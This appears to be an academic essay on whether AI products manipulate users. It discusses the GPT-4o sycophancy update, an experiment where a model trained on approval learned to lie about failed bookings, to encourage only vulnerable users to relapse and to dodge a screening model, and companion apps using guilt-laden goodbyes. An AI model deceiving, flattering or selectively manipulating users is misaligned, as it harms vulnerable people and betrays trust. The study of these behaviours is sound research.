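Another reply to the provider's argument is that the system's makers intended more than engagement, since someone who rewards whatever raises return visits has, in a sense, chosen in advance every tactic that will raise them. Such a person resembles a sales manager who pays staff entirely by commission and takes care never to ask how they sell. It would be odd to say that the manager intended each trick, but he is reckless, and we can hold him responsible on that ground. Carroll and colleagues likewise insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of systems that behave in ways they did not foresee.

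The case for intention is stronger when the makers know about the tactic and keep it. Even then, they can foresee an effect without intending it, as a dentist foresees pain. A team that learns that a chatbot's sad goodbyes lengthen sessions and keeps them for that reason is using them intentionally, whereas a team that just hasn't got round to removing them is negligent. Engineers may also never learn which replies made the winning version perform better than the others.

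An incident at OpenAI shows how a system can manipulate users when nobody means it to. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse whatever they seemed to feel. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

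Nobody seems to have wanted a model that flattered users, and OpenAI withdrew the version once it knew of the problem, even though trial users had liked it. The choice of metric is harder to excuse, because a thumbs-up doesn't show whether an answer was useful or merely pleasing. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might include, but they do not offer a definition.

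A system has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so increases its reward in training. One can find incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If a path runs from the system's choice of reply, through the user's guilt, to a longer session and so to the reward, the system has an incentive to affect the user's guilt. Systems rewarded over long periods have more scope for this kind of influence, because effects such as addiction take more than one step to develop. A system may not learn a behaviour it has an incentive for, because the behaviour may never occur in training. A language model may also manipulate without an incentive, by reproducing manipulative lines from the novels and web pages it learned from.

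The paper counts a system as intending a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, whether or not the system is conscious. The definition is meant to separate a systematic pattern from a fluke, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act (2023)* uses it to interpret the word "purposefully" in that law. One possible test is to change the consequences of a behaviour and see whether the system adapts, for example by checking whether a chatbot stops making sad remarks once they no longer prolong conversations. The result could easily depend on whether the model is retrained. Another round of training might remove the remarks, while the finished model, without further training, might keep making them out of something like habit. In that case the training process responds to consequences but the chatbot does not, roughly as evolution responds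 to consequences but the orchid does not.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Open guilt trips are hard to classify this way, because the victim usually knows what is happening and could still refuse.

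*Harm* means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, but it can be hard to say what would otherwise have happened. For the viewer who meant to be asleep by eleven, the alternative to the feed might be sleep, a rival feed or a television series. The paper also warns against counting every intentional influence as manipulation. A program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises, for example, is supposed to change what the student believes.

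On this analysis, the short-video feed clearly has an incentive to keep people watching, but its intent is hard to establish and its harm depends on the viewer. The focus app influences its user openly and at the user's request. The companion chatbot is the most troubling of the four products because it could combine all the features, several of which researchers have tested separately.

### Training a model on approval

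In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues examined whether an incentive alone can produce manipulative behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

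Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user could not see the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation, such as going back to drugs, and gave good ratings for encouragement to give in. The model learned to encourage them.

Most real users would presumably not reward that, so the researchers made only 2% of the users in the second setting susceptible, by giving them backgrounds that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and kept giving the others sensible advice. It did so even when the backgrounds did not say anyone was gullible.

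An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose 70% of all users give sensible advice a thumbs-up, while 90% of the susceptible 2% and 10% of everyone else give one to encouragement.

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 70.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 10% = 11.6% |
| Encourages only the susceptible | 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 70% = 70.4% |

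Encouraging every user would sharply lower ratings, but encouraging only the susceptible ones earns slightly higher ratings than honesty does. A company watching the average rating would see a slight improvement but couldn't tell from it which users had been harmed.

Adding conventional safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to screen out bad conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by casting doubt on the weather. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained models often scored no worse than before.

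The researchers also had the model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, which recalls the sincere engineer who believes that longer viewing means happier viewers. Williams and colleagues do not treat this as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply. The model's selectivity is better evidence of intent, just as we would not think it was an accident if a man encouraged only his most gullible friends to drink.

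No real people took part, however, and the researchers designed the susceptible users to reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what this kind of training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma-2, learned similar behaviour.

### When users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes the closest real-world counterpart of the sad remark. The researchers tested six popular companion apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o wrote the user's side, chatting for four messages before the researchers had it say goodbye, and two of them then judged the app's reply. Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative by their criteria, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs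 to support mental health, produced none in 200.

To test whether such replies keep people talking, the researchers used their own bot. They had 1,161 adults chat with it for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could stay for up to ten more minutes. In the table, the shares come from the apps and the other two columns from the experiment.

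| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Further messages (mean) | Seconds stayed (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Acts out grabbing the user's arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Says it needs the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |

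(A sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, accounted for 3% in the apps, and the experiment left it out. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.)

Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained many of the extra messages. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the prolonged conversations and found that about three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving. One asked, "Are you threatening me?", which an engagement metric would count as another message. However, the participants had said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so the results are only a rough guide to how people behave when they decide to leave on their own.

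The table also gives some reason to doubt that the apps arrived at these replies by optimising for longer sessions. The most common tactic in the apps was one of the weakest in the experiment, while the strongest, hinting at secrets, was among the less common. A system that had learned from session lengths should use that tactic much more often. Imitation might explain the pattern better, since lovers in fiction often protest that it is too soon to leave, and users of some apps write the characters themselves. This is only a guess, because the experiment used a different chatbot and participants who had talked to it for only 15 minutes. But if it is right, the replies were not even a by-product of pursuing engagement, and the provider is responsible for them because it left them in.

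*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* concludes from the absence of manipulative goodbyes in Flourish that they are a design choice. Their absence shows that a provider can avoid them, but a provider that has them may simply have failed to fix a problem it could have fixed. Ignorance is still a poor excuse, because the study named the five other apps, and any provider that has kept such replies since then has had the chance to find out about them.

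Providers may not gain from manipulative goodbyes in the long run. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that these goodbyes made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it. A company that measures session length would keep them, but it might drop them if it measured renewals instead.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed sixteen people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had had romantic relationships with AI companions. Most of them also shared extracts from their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need looking after and pushed the relationship forward. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker say that the systems "are designed to hold onto users tightly". Chat logs are good evidence of what a companion wrote but not of why it wrote it, and interviews with sixteen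 volunteers don't establish how often this happens.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets (2026)* summarises contrary evidence from a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming.

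### Attempts and effects

Someone might laugh at the chatbot's sad remark and go to bed. If manipulation depends on what the influencer does, the chatbot has still manipulated them, or at least tried to, though a person who cares only about harm would have nothing to object to. Researchers at Google DeepMind measured the attempt and the effect separately in nine studies using the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*).

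Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then read cards arguing for one side, while others talked to the model, which had a hidden instruction to win them over. In one version the researchers also told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other they named no techniques and told it not to deceive anyone. Finally, participants gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

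To count attempts at manipulation, another model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked the model being tested to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only its hidden goal. The second figure is more relevant to the provider's argument, because nobody had told the model to use these techniques.

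More frequent attempts at manipulation did not consistently change more minds. On policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between them, although one used the techniques more than three times as often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, perhaps because they backfire or because the model used them when a participant was already resisting. The results differed for supplements, where only the model with manipulative instructions reversed more opinions than the cards did.

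Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately bypassing a person's capacity to reason, but their count includes any appeal to guilt, deliberate or not. Their measure of effect also includes people whom the model persuaded with good arguments. They did not study companionship or attempts to prolong a conversation, so we cannot apply their figures to the chatbot at bedtime.

In experiments like this one, a person also gives the model its goal. The same is true of the work by Shen and colleagues that *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster (2026)* builds on, in which chatbots with hidden incentives shifted the beliefs of people asking for everyday advice. Such studies show that a model can influence people covertly when someone wants it to. The evidence for tactics that nobody wanted comes from the simulated users, the GPT-4o update and, less certainly, the companion apps.

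### Carelessness, harm and what developers say they want

Longer sessions and changed opinions do not by themselves support Klenk's account, because either carelessness or harm can occur without the other. A provider might tune its chatbot purely on return visits and find that people come back for good, clearly explained advice. Nobody suffers, but on Klenk's account the provider is manipulating its users, because it would have kept whatever brought them back. The opposite case is also possible. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes systems designed to comfort people that end up deepening their dependence. If the designers of such a system had thought hard about whether each reply helped users understand their situation, they would have done harm without the indifference that Klenk has in mind.

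Evidence about how a method came to be chosen does support the account. In the experiment with simulated users, the ratings were the entire reward, so a reply that earned a thumbs-up by lying was rewarded just as much as one that earned it by giving the user a reason. This built carelessness, in Klenk's sense, into the training, and the harmful tactics followed from it. Whether to call the result manipulation depends partly on how we define the word. The user's complaint is clearer. Unlike someone kept awake by a thunderstorm, the chatbot's user can blame a company for rewarding whatever kept people talking without asking what that was.

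This makes developers' stated aims relevant, since they bear on what a company would have rewarded. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance, and that it should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives. OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether people do what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. In January 2026, when it announced plans for advertising in ChatGPT, it repeated that it does not optimise for time spent.

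The 2025 statement adds that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. But a lonely user who cannot stay away returns as often as a satisfied one. It matters whether the company only monitors that figure or trains on it. X has published the weights in its ranking formula, but neither company's statement gives the equivalent for a chatbot.

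## Transparency: whether disclosure makes an influence legitimate

A provider accused of manipulating people could disclose all its methods, including how the feed ranks clips, which replies earn the chatbot a reward, and why the meditation reminder arrives at nine in the evening. On one influential account of manipulation, this would be a complete defence, because people who understand what is influencing them cannot be manipulated. Critics reply that manipulation can succeed even when it is done openly.

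### Influence that people cannot see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. An influence is hidden if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. The manipulator must intend the influence to be hidden, and usually exploits a weakness in how the person makes decisions. Their longer article, *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World*, adds that concealment is the only necessary condition, that exploiting a weakness is a means of influencing someone secretly, and that tailoring the influence to one person makes it more worrying.

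The argument for this definition starts from autonomy. Everyone is always under some influence, but a decision is still a person's own if they act on reasons they recognise as theirs. When they know that someone wants them to do something, they can weigh that up with everything else. They may go along with it, resist it or ask what the other person has to gain, but they can explain whatever they decide. If the influence is hidden, they cannot take it into account, and they would explain their own behaviour wrongly. This is why people who discover they have been manipulated often say they feel like puppets.

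The longer article illustrates the point with someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one version, friends who want company keep putting martinis in front of her until she has one. In another, other friends know that she plans to spend the evening drinking and worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is bound to see them. She reads the articles and stays sober, unaware of the plan. Susser and colleagues say that only the second group manipulates her, although it gets her to do what she thinks best. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, probably only the first group manipulates her, because the martinis draw her away from what she has reason to want, while the articles draw her towards it.

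The two accounts also differ on the viewer who meant to be asleep by eleven. Under Noggle's Mistake Account, the feed manipulates her if it leads her to act against her own judgement. Susser and colleagues hold that someone who knowingly struggles with a temptation and loses has still made the choice herself. They apply the same reasoning to Uber's practice of lining up a driver's next ride before the current one ended. Drivers probably understood this, so they may have felt pressured but not tricked. Susser and colleagues also find no manipulation in the messages that Uber sent to drivers who were trying to log out, such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" But they condemn maps that mixed current demand with predicted demand, because these misled drivers about where they would earn more.

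Autoplay and the streak would probably both meet this standard, but they might not if the provider secretly adjusted them to each user. Susser and colleagues say they would worry about Uber's log-out messages if Uber matched the earnings targets to drivers' unpaid bills.

### Guilt trips and the former employee

Klenk defines manipulation by carelessness rather than concealment, and collects cases in which the manipulator hides nothing. In one, which Klenk takes from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that she will make her parents sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice may know exactly what Mike is doing, yet it still seems manipulative. In another, Zaire, an expert in online marketing, starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches.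 She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she begins to wonder whether she should have children after all.

Susser and colleagues reply that open pressure is a different kind of influence, and may be a different wrong. If Janice could not resist, Mike coerced her. If she could have resisted and didn't, she acted on bad reasons, but she knew what they were. Susser and colleagues also suspect that people who seem to use guilt openly are usually trying, and failing, to hide what they are doing.

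This reply leaves out the common situation where resisting is possible but hard, and someone has deliberately made it harder. Janice, for example, could have gone to New York. Saying that she acted on bad reasons describes her mistake, if it was one, but not what Mike did to cause it.

Sax (2021), in *Optimization of What?*, offers a hypothetical case closer to the running examples. A former Headspace data scientist uses the company's meditation app, knowing everything about how the company studies and influences its users. When an offer arrives, she can explain that Headspace has inferred that she is insecure about some aspect of her mental health and has picked this moment to sell her a related service. She may still buy it. On the hidden-influence account, the offer does not manipulate her, though it could manipulate another user who received it at the same hour and responded in the same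 way. Sax finds this implausible because the company treats both users identically, looking for whatever moves them and using it for its own ends. Sax holds that manipulators never announce what they are doing, but that they can succeed even after the other person has found out.

The imaginary case of the former employee shows that understanding an influence is different from being able to resist it, and the argument from authorship establishes only that openness gives people the understanding. Because the case is imaginary, it is not evidence that knowledge fails to protect people. Someone with her training might delete the offer without hesitation.

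Klenk has a more general objection. If manipulation has to stay hidden, then whether Mike manipulates Janice can depend on whether she happens to see through him, although he does the same thing either way. Klenk also fears that governments would respond by teaching the public to spot tricks, which is easier than restraining the companies that use them. Susser and colleagues can answer much of this. They compare manipulation to deception, which succeeds only if the other person ends up with a false belief. Since nobody can check millions of users' states of mind, they propose judging *manipulative practices*, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A company that uses such a strategy is at fault even if some users see through it. They also reject leaving individuals to defend themselves.

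The choice between these views affects what a provider has to answer for. If manipulation must be hidden, a provider that fully explains its streak has answered the charge of manipulation, and critics need a separate objection, such as unfair pressure. The explanation still counts in the provider's favour if manipulation can be open, but it doesn't settle the matter. The late-night viewer has much the same complaint on either view, because she has still lost ninety minutes even if she knows how autoplay works.

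### Harmless secrets

Some hidden influences seem to wrong nobody. Klenk mentions a nurse who assists at an operation and whose influence the patient never notices. This case is easy to explain, since the nurse isn't trying to conceal anything. A surprise party is harder to explain. The guest's friends rely on his trust and invent a reason to bring him to a restaurant, and he is delighted when he walks in and learns the real one. By the definition, they still manipulate him, because they intend to hide their influence and succeed.

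Susser and colleagues could accept this, because they allow that a benefit can justify manipulation. They say this of the cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, which they consider plausibly manipulative. But if the party needs so little justification, knowing that an influence is hidden does very little to help us decide whether anyone should object to it.

Secrecy also has practical drawbacks, even in a product that serves its user well. Suppose the focus app, instead of blocking video sites, secretly made them load very slowly between nine and noon. Many students would give up and go back to work, as they had wanted to, and some would admire the trick when they found out. But others would spend the morning trying to fix their internet connection, and none of them could adjust or switch off the feature while they didn't know about it.

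### What a provider can disclose

Sunstein objects that it is unclear what someone would have to reveal for an influence not to count as hidden. A graphic warning on a cigarette packet is in plain view, but few smokers could describe the psychology behind it. Does the government have to print an explanation of that too? Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum answer that people only need to be able to rely on reasonable assumptions. Smokers can guess that health officials want to put them off smoking by informing and disgusting them. If it emerged that the alcohol industry had paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers, smokers would rightly feel manipulated, even though the picture would be the same and work in the same way.

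A provider can therefore disclose that it is influencing people, how the influence works, or what it is for, and it can disclose one of these while concealing another. Susser, in *Invisible Influence* (2019), asks companies that adapt their products to each user to disclose all three. The table gives a rough guess at what users of the four products would know without an explanation.

| Product | That it influences them | How it works | What it is for |
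|---|---|---|---|
| Focus app | Yes, the lock is obvious | Yes, it follows hours they chose | Yes, their own plan for the morning |
| Meditation app | Yes, the reminder and streak are on screen | Roughly, since people dislike losing a long streak | Partly: calm, but also renewals |
| Short-video feed | Vaguely, since something must pick the clips | Hardly: predictions from their past behaviour | Broadly: advertising |
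| Companion chatbot | Often not, since a sad remark seems part of the conversation | No: tuning on ratings and retention | Often not: their return |

The focus app has almost nothing left to disclose. The meditation app could easily add that it wants users to renew, and few would be shocked. For the feed, the most useful disclosure would be about the individual viewer. X's published weights show how much a reply counts in general, but not why a viewer is seeing this clip now. She would learn more from being told that the system picked it because she usually keeps watching this kind of thing when she is up late.

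The chatbot is the most difficult case. Its provider could tell users that it rewards replies that bring people back, and they might then be less affected by a sad goodbye. But the provider may be unable to say whether the tuning produced any particular remark. This is a problem for the hidden-influence account, which requires the manipulator to intend the concealment. A provider that has never noticed the sad remarks cannot intend to hide them. The account therefore implies that the chatbot's user has not been manipulated, although this user knows less about the influence than users of the other three products do.

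The timing of a disclosure also matters. *Invisible Influence* describes how people stop noticing a technology once they are used to it, as a carpenter attends to the nail and forgets the hammer. A viewer may have read about ranking in the help pages and still not think about it while watching. Susser suggests that designers should sometimes make a product less smooth so that users notice what it is doing. For example, a feed might stop after forty minutes and tell the viewer how long she has been watching. This tells her far less about how the feed works than a published ranking formula would, but she gets the information when she can use it.

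### Principles for designers

Advice to designers about disclosure is older than any of these products. In 1999 Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed eight principles for people who create persuasive technology:

- Do not aim at an outcome that would be unethical if a person brought it about without the technology, or if it came about without persuasion.
- Do not act from a motive that would be unethical in ordinary persuasion.
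- Take responsibility for every outcome you could reasonably have predicted.
- Respect users' privacy at least as much as your own.
- Examine closely any product that passes personal information to a third party.
- Disclose your motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless this would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
- Do not misinform people in order to persuade them.
- Never try to persuade people of something if you would not consent to others persuading you of it.

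Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander suggested treating the principles like risk factors, so that the more of them a design breaks, the more likely it is to be unethical.

Their disclosure principle separates motives from intended outcomes, which helps with the question of what an influence is for. They imagined three people who all intend the same outcome, that a stranger eats more fruit and vegetables. One wants to improve the stranger's life, another wants to sell the family farm's produce, and the third hopes the stranger will eat something rotten and get sick. Similarly, the maker of the meditation app could truthfully say that the streak is there to help people meditate every day, which would disclose the intended outcome but not the maker's interest in renewals.

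The last principle is Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's version of the golden rule. A simple reading would permit a lot, because designers may not share their users' weaknesses. An engineer who always puts the phone away at ten, for example, might happily agree to an endless feed. The pair drew support from John Rawls, who asked what rules people would accept if they did not know their position in society. On that reading, the engineer would have to decide whether to approve the feed without knowing whether he will be its designer or someone who cannot stop watching it.

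The exception to the disclosure principle gives providers wide latitude, because almost any company can describe its goal as ethical and say that disclosure would spoil the effect. But researchers can test whether disclosure does spoil it.

### Experiments on disclosed nudges

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that the mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark". George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this idea in 2015, using forms on which people state what treatment they would want if they were too ill to speak for themselves. Some answers were already selected, but participants could change them. The researchers told some participants about these defaults before they filled in the form, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The defaults influenced people's choices despite the disclosure. But the forms were hypothetical, so nobody's treatment depended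 on them.

*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), by Hendrik Bruns and others, reports a laboratory experiment that tested different kinds of disclosure separately. Participants could give money to reduce carbon emissions, and a suggested default amount raised what they gave. The researchers also told some participants that the default might influence them, others what it was for, and others both. None of these messages significantly changed the default's effect. Each comparison involved between 210 and 333 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a small difference.

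*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants in all. Each study compared a nudge that came with a disclosure message with the same sort of nudge without one. On average, people were slightly more likely to follow the disclosed nudges, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Roughly, if 50 people in 100 followed a hidden nudge, about 55 would follow a disclosed one. Disclosure had no clear effect on attitudes, such as people's views of the nudge or whoever was behind it. An earlier version of the analysis, *'Fear of the Light'?*, covered 19 studies and found no difference in effectiveness.

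The small advantage may not be real. Journals tend to publish striking results, so the researchers tried several ways of correcting for this. Two corrections moved the estimate to −0.09 and −0.04, neither distinguishable from zero, while another raised it to 0.40. Some of the disclosure messages also asked participants to help the researchers, and that request may have inflated the average. The evidence gives little support to Bovens's worry, but it does not show that openness makes nudges stronger.

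It also comes from a narrow range of situations. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 results, and most of the studies took place online, with small or imaginary stakes. The two results that the analysis classes as field experiments, both about food, averaged only 0.02. Michaelsen's *Transparency and nudging* (2024), a review of the same literature, also finds that disclosure does not generally weaken nudges and that problems with the studies' methods limit the conclusions. A default that someone encounters once in an experiment is very different from a feed that picks the next clip hundreds of times a week.

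Studies may also find no difference between disclosed and hidden nudges because neither has an effect. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses in which the average effect of nudges became indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias. That average covers many techniques, so it does not show that every nudge is ineffective. But only some studies of disclosure included a group that received no nudge, and without such a group researchers cannot tell whether the nudge had an effect for disclosure to weaken. When Bruns and colleagues looked only at studies with such a group, they found no significant difference between disclosed and hidden nudges.

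### When disclosure changes nothing

Supporters of nudging can welcome these results. People who still accept a default after learning its purpose have had a chance to refuse it, so on the hidden-influence account the decision is their own. The results also weaken the excuse for not disclosing methods that Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander left open, because a provider with a good goal rarely needs to withhold its methods if disclosure rarely stops a nudge from working.

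But the same results might mean that people cannot make much use of what they learn. A warning does little good if people behave the same way with or without it. Perhaps Sax's former employee is typical, and people understand what is happening to them but go along with it anyway.

Whether disclosure makes a nudge legitimate depends on why the nudge works. Some people keep a default because they take it as a recommendation, and an explanation may give them a good reason to follow it. Others keep it because changing it takes effort, which an explanation does not reduce. Average effects do not distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 people in 100 would, on reflection, want to donate to a climate fund and 50 would not, and that a donation is preselected on the form.

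| | Donors among the 50 who would want to | Donors among the 50 who would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden default | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Disclosed, and people ignore the message | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Disclosed, and people use the message | 48 | 12 | 60 |

In the last row, 26 more people do what they would want on reflection, but a researcher who counted only donations would see no change. To find out whether disclosure protects people, researchers have to ask them what they want as well as record what they do, or give them an easy chance to change their minds later.

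A student who knows exactly how the focus app works still can't open a video site at ten in the morning. This isn't a failure of disclosure, because the student wants the lock to hold. If the late-night viewer still watches until half past twelve after a full explanation of the feed, she knows more about why she is awake, but the explanation hasn't helped her go to bed.

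## Autonomy: whether people would endorse the influence and the goals it gives them

The student and the late-night viewer both understand what is influencing them, but only the student would say they approve of it. The next morning, the viewer would probably say she wishes the feed had stopped at eleven. An endorsement test relies on answers like these, and counts an influence as legitimate if the person approves of it or would approve under stated conditions. The conditions matter because people sometimes approve of things they have misunderstood, and because an influence can produce the approval that seems to justify it.

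Many of the proposed conditions come from theories of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that are not the product of manipulative or distorting forces. This fairly describes how people use the word, but the definition is circular if we also explain manipulation as a loss of autonomy. Philosophers have therefore tried to explain what makes a motive someone's own without first deciding which influences are manipulative.

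### Wanting the desire one acts on

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* distinguishes desires to do things from desires about desires. Wanting to watch another clip is a first-order desire, and wanting to be rid of that desire is a second-order one. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a person's *will* as the desire that produces action, and a *second-order volition* as a wish that a particular desire be one's will. People have free will, in Frankfurt's sense, when the desire they act on is the one they want to act on.

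The endorsement test counts an influence as legitimate if it leads people to act on desires they want to act on. At eleven o'clock the viewer wants both to watch another clip and to sleep, and she wants to act on the desire to sleep. The feed fails the test because it leads her to keep watching. She resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes a drug despite hating his craving for it. The focus app passes because it stops the student from acting on a desire that the student does not want to act on.

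Frankfurt also described the *wanton*, who acts on whichever desire is strongest and does not care which one that is. Many people use their phones this way at times. They neither approve nor disapprove of autoplay, so the test cannot settle whether its influence on them is legitimate, though they may be the easiest viewers to keep.

A more serious problem is that the technology can also shape second-order desires. Suppose the companion chatbot told its user every evening that devoted people stay up for those they love. After a few months he might want another hour of conversation and be proud of wanting it. He would endorse his desire, but only because the conversations had led him to.

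### How the approval came about

Gerald Dworkin added a condition to rule out such cases. In his early formula, people are autonomous if they identify with their desires and have *procedural independence*, which means that nothing has influenced this identification in a way that makes it alien to them. An influence passes this test if people identify with the desires it gives them and came to do so with their critical faculties in working order. The chatbot's nightly lessons in devotion would fail. A teacher who trains pupils to find holes in their own arguments also influences how they reflect, but the pupils reflect better as a result. Dworkin wanted to separate influences that improve reflection from those that subvert it. To apply his test to a new product, we first have to decide which kind of influence it has, and that is most of what we hoped to learn by asking whether people endorse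 it.

Dworkin later dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, his revised view requires, among other things, that they be able to ask whether they identify with them. A streak leaves that ability intact, but few people will use it at ten to midnight, just after a reminder that they could lose a 200-day streak.

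John Christman looked at the history of the desire instead. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he held that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception and of anything that inhibits it. To apply this test, we would show the meditation app's user how her wish to keep the streak came about, through a counter, a reminder and perhaps some experiments on when to send it. She might not mind, since she downloaded the app to get that sort of push, or she might be appalled. We could not learn which from the strength of her wish alone. The test is also a reason for disclosure, because people can hardly judge a process they know nothing about.

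Christman's earlier test goes wrong when a bad process has a good result. A violinist whose father bullied her into practising as a child might love playing, even though she would have resisted him if she could and would stop any other parent from doing the same. It would be strange to tell her that the love is not her own. In later work, Christman asks whether people feel alienated from a trait when they consider how they came by it, and the violinist does not. But this change also makes the test easier for apps to pass, since a user who resents how an app hooked her may by now be fond of the habit.

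### Other people and real alternatives

All these tests examine one person's reflection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such theories procedural, meaning they are neutral about what people want, and contrasts them with substantive theories, which are not neutral. Relational accounts, which can be procedural or substantive, hold that autonomy also depends on a person's relationships and social position. They grew largely out of feminist philosophy. Stoljar (2024) writes in *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* that early feminist writers distrusted the idea of autonomy itself because it seemed to promote a "masculinist" ideal of the person.

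A common example in this literature is a wife who defers to her husband in everything and sincerely approves of doing so. Marina Oshana holds that the wife's approval is not enough to make her autonomous, because an autonomous person must actually have control over her life, which includes having acceptable alternatives. Andrea Westlund asks whether the wife is disposed to answer for her commitments when others challenge them.

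These ideas apply most directly to the companion chatbot. A lonely man may truthfully say that he is glad of every conversation. On Oshana's account, his approval counts for less if he has nobody else to talk to. Westlund's account adds the concern that he may have lost touch with everyone who would have asked him about the chatbot. Self-improvement tools can raise relational worries too. Owens (2019) argues that wearable devices that subject people to biomedical and consumerist norms risk undermining autonomous deliberation, even though the wearers chose the devices.

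Relational tests of autonomy risk overruling people who know their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in diverse societies disagree deeply about the value of lives of obedience or secondary status, even when those who live them embrace them freely. The claim that a man's affection for a chatbot isn't really his own is serious and could easily be false.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

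Thaler and Sunstein proposed a standard of this kind for nudges, which should make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". They aim to improve people's welfare, and treat people's own judgements as a good but imperfect guide to it. *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) explains the standard using invented people.

Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his pills, so he is glad when his doctor texts him reminders. He already had a clear preference, and the texts help him act on it. Ted smokes and wishes he had never started. Graphic warnings on the packets upset him so much that he quits, and he is glad he did. Judging an influence by whether the person would endorse it works well for both men, and for the focus app, whose user has much the same problem as Ted.

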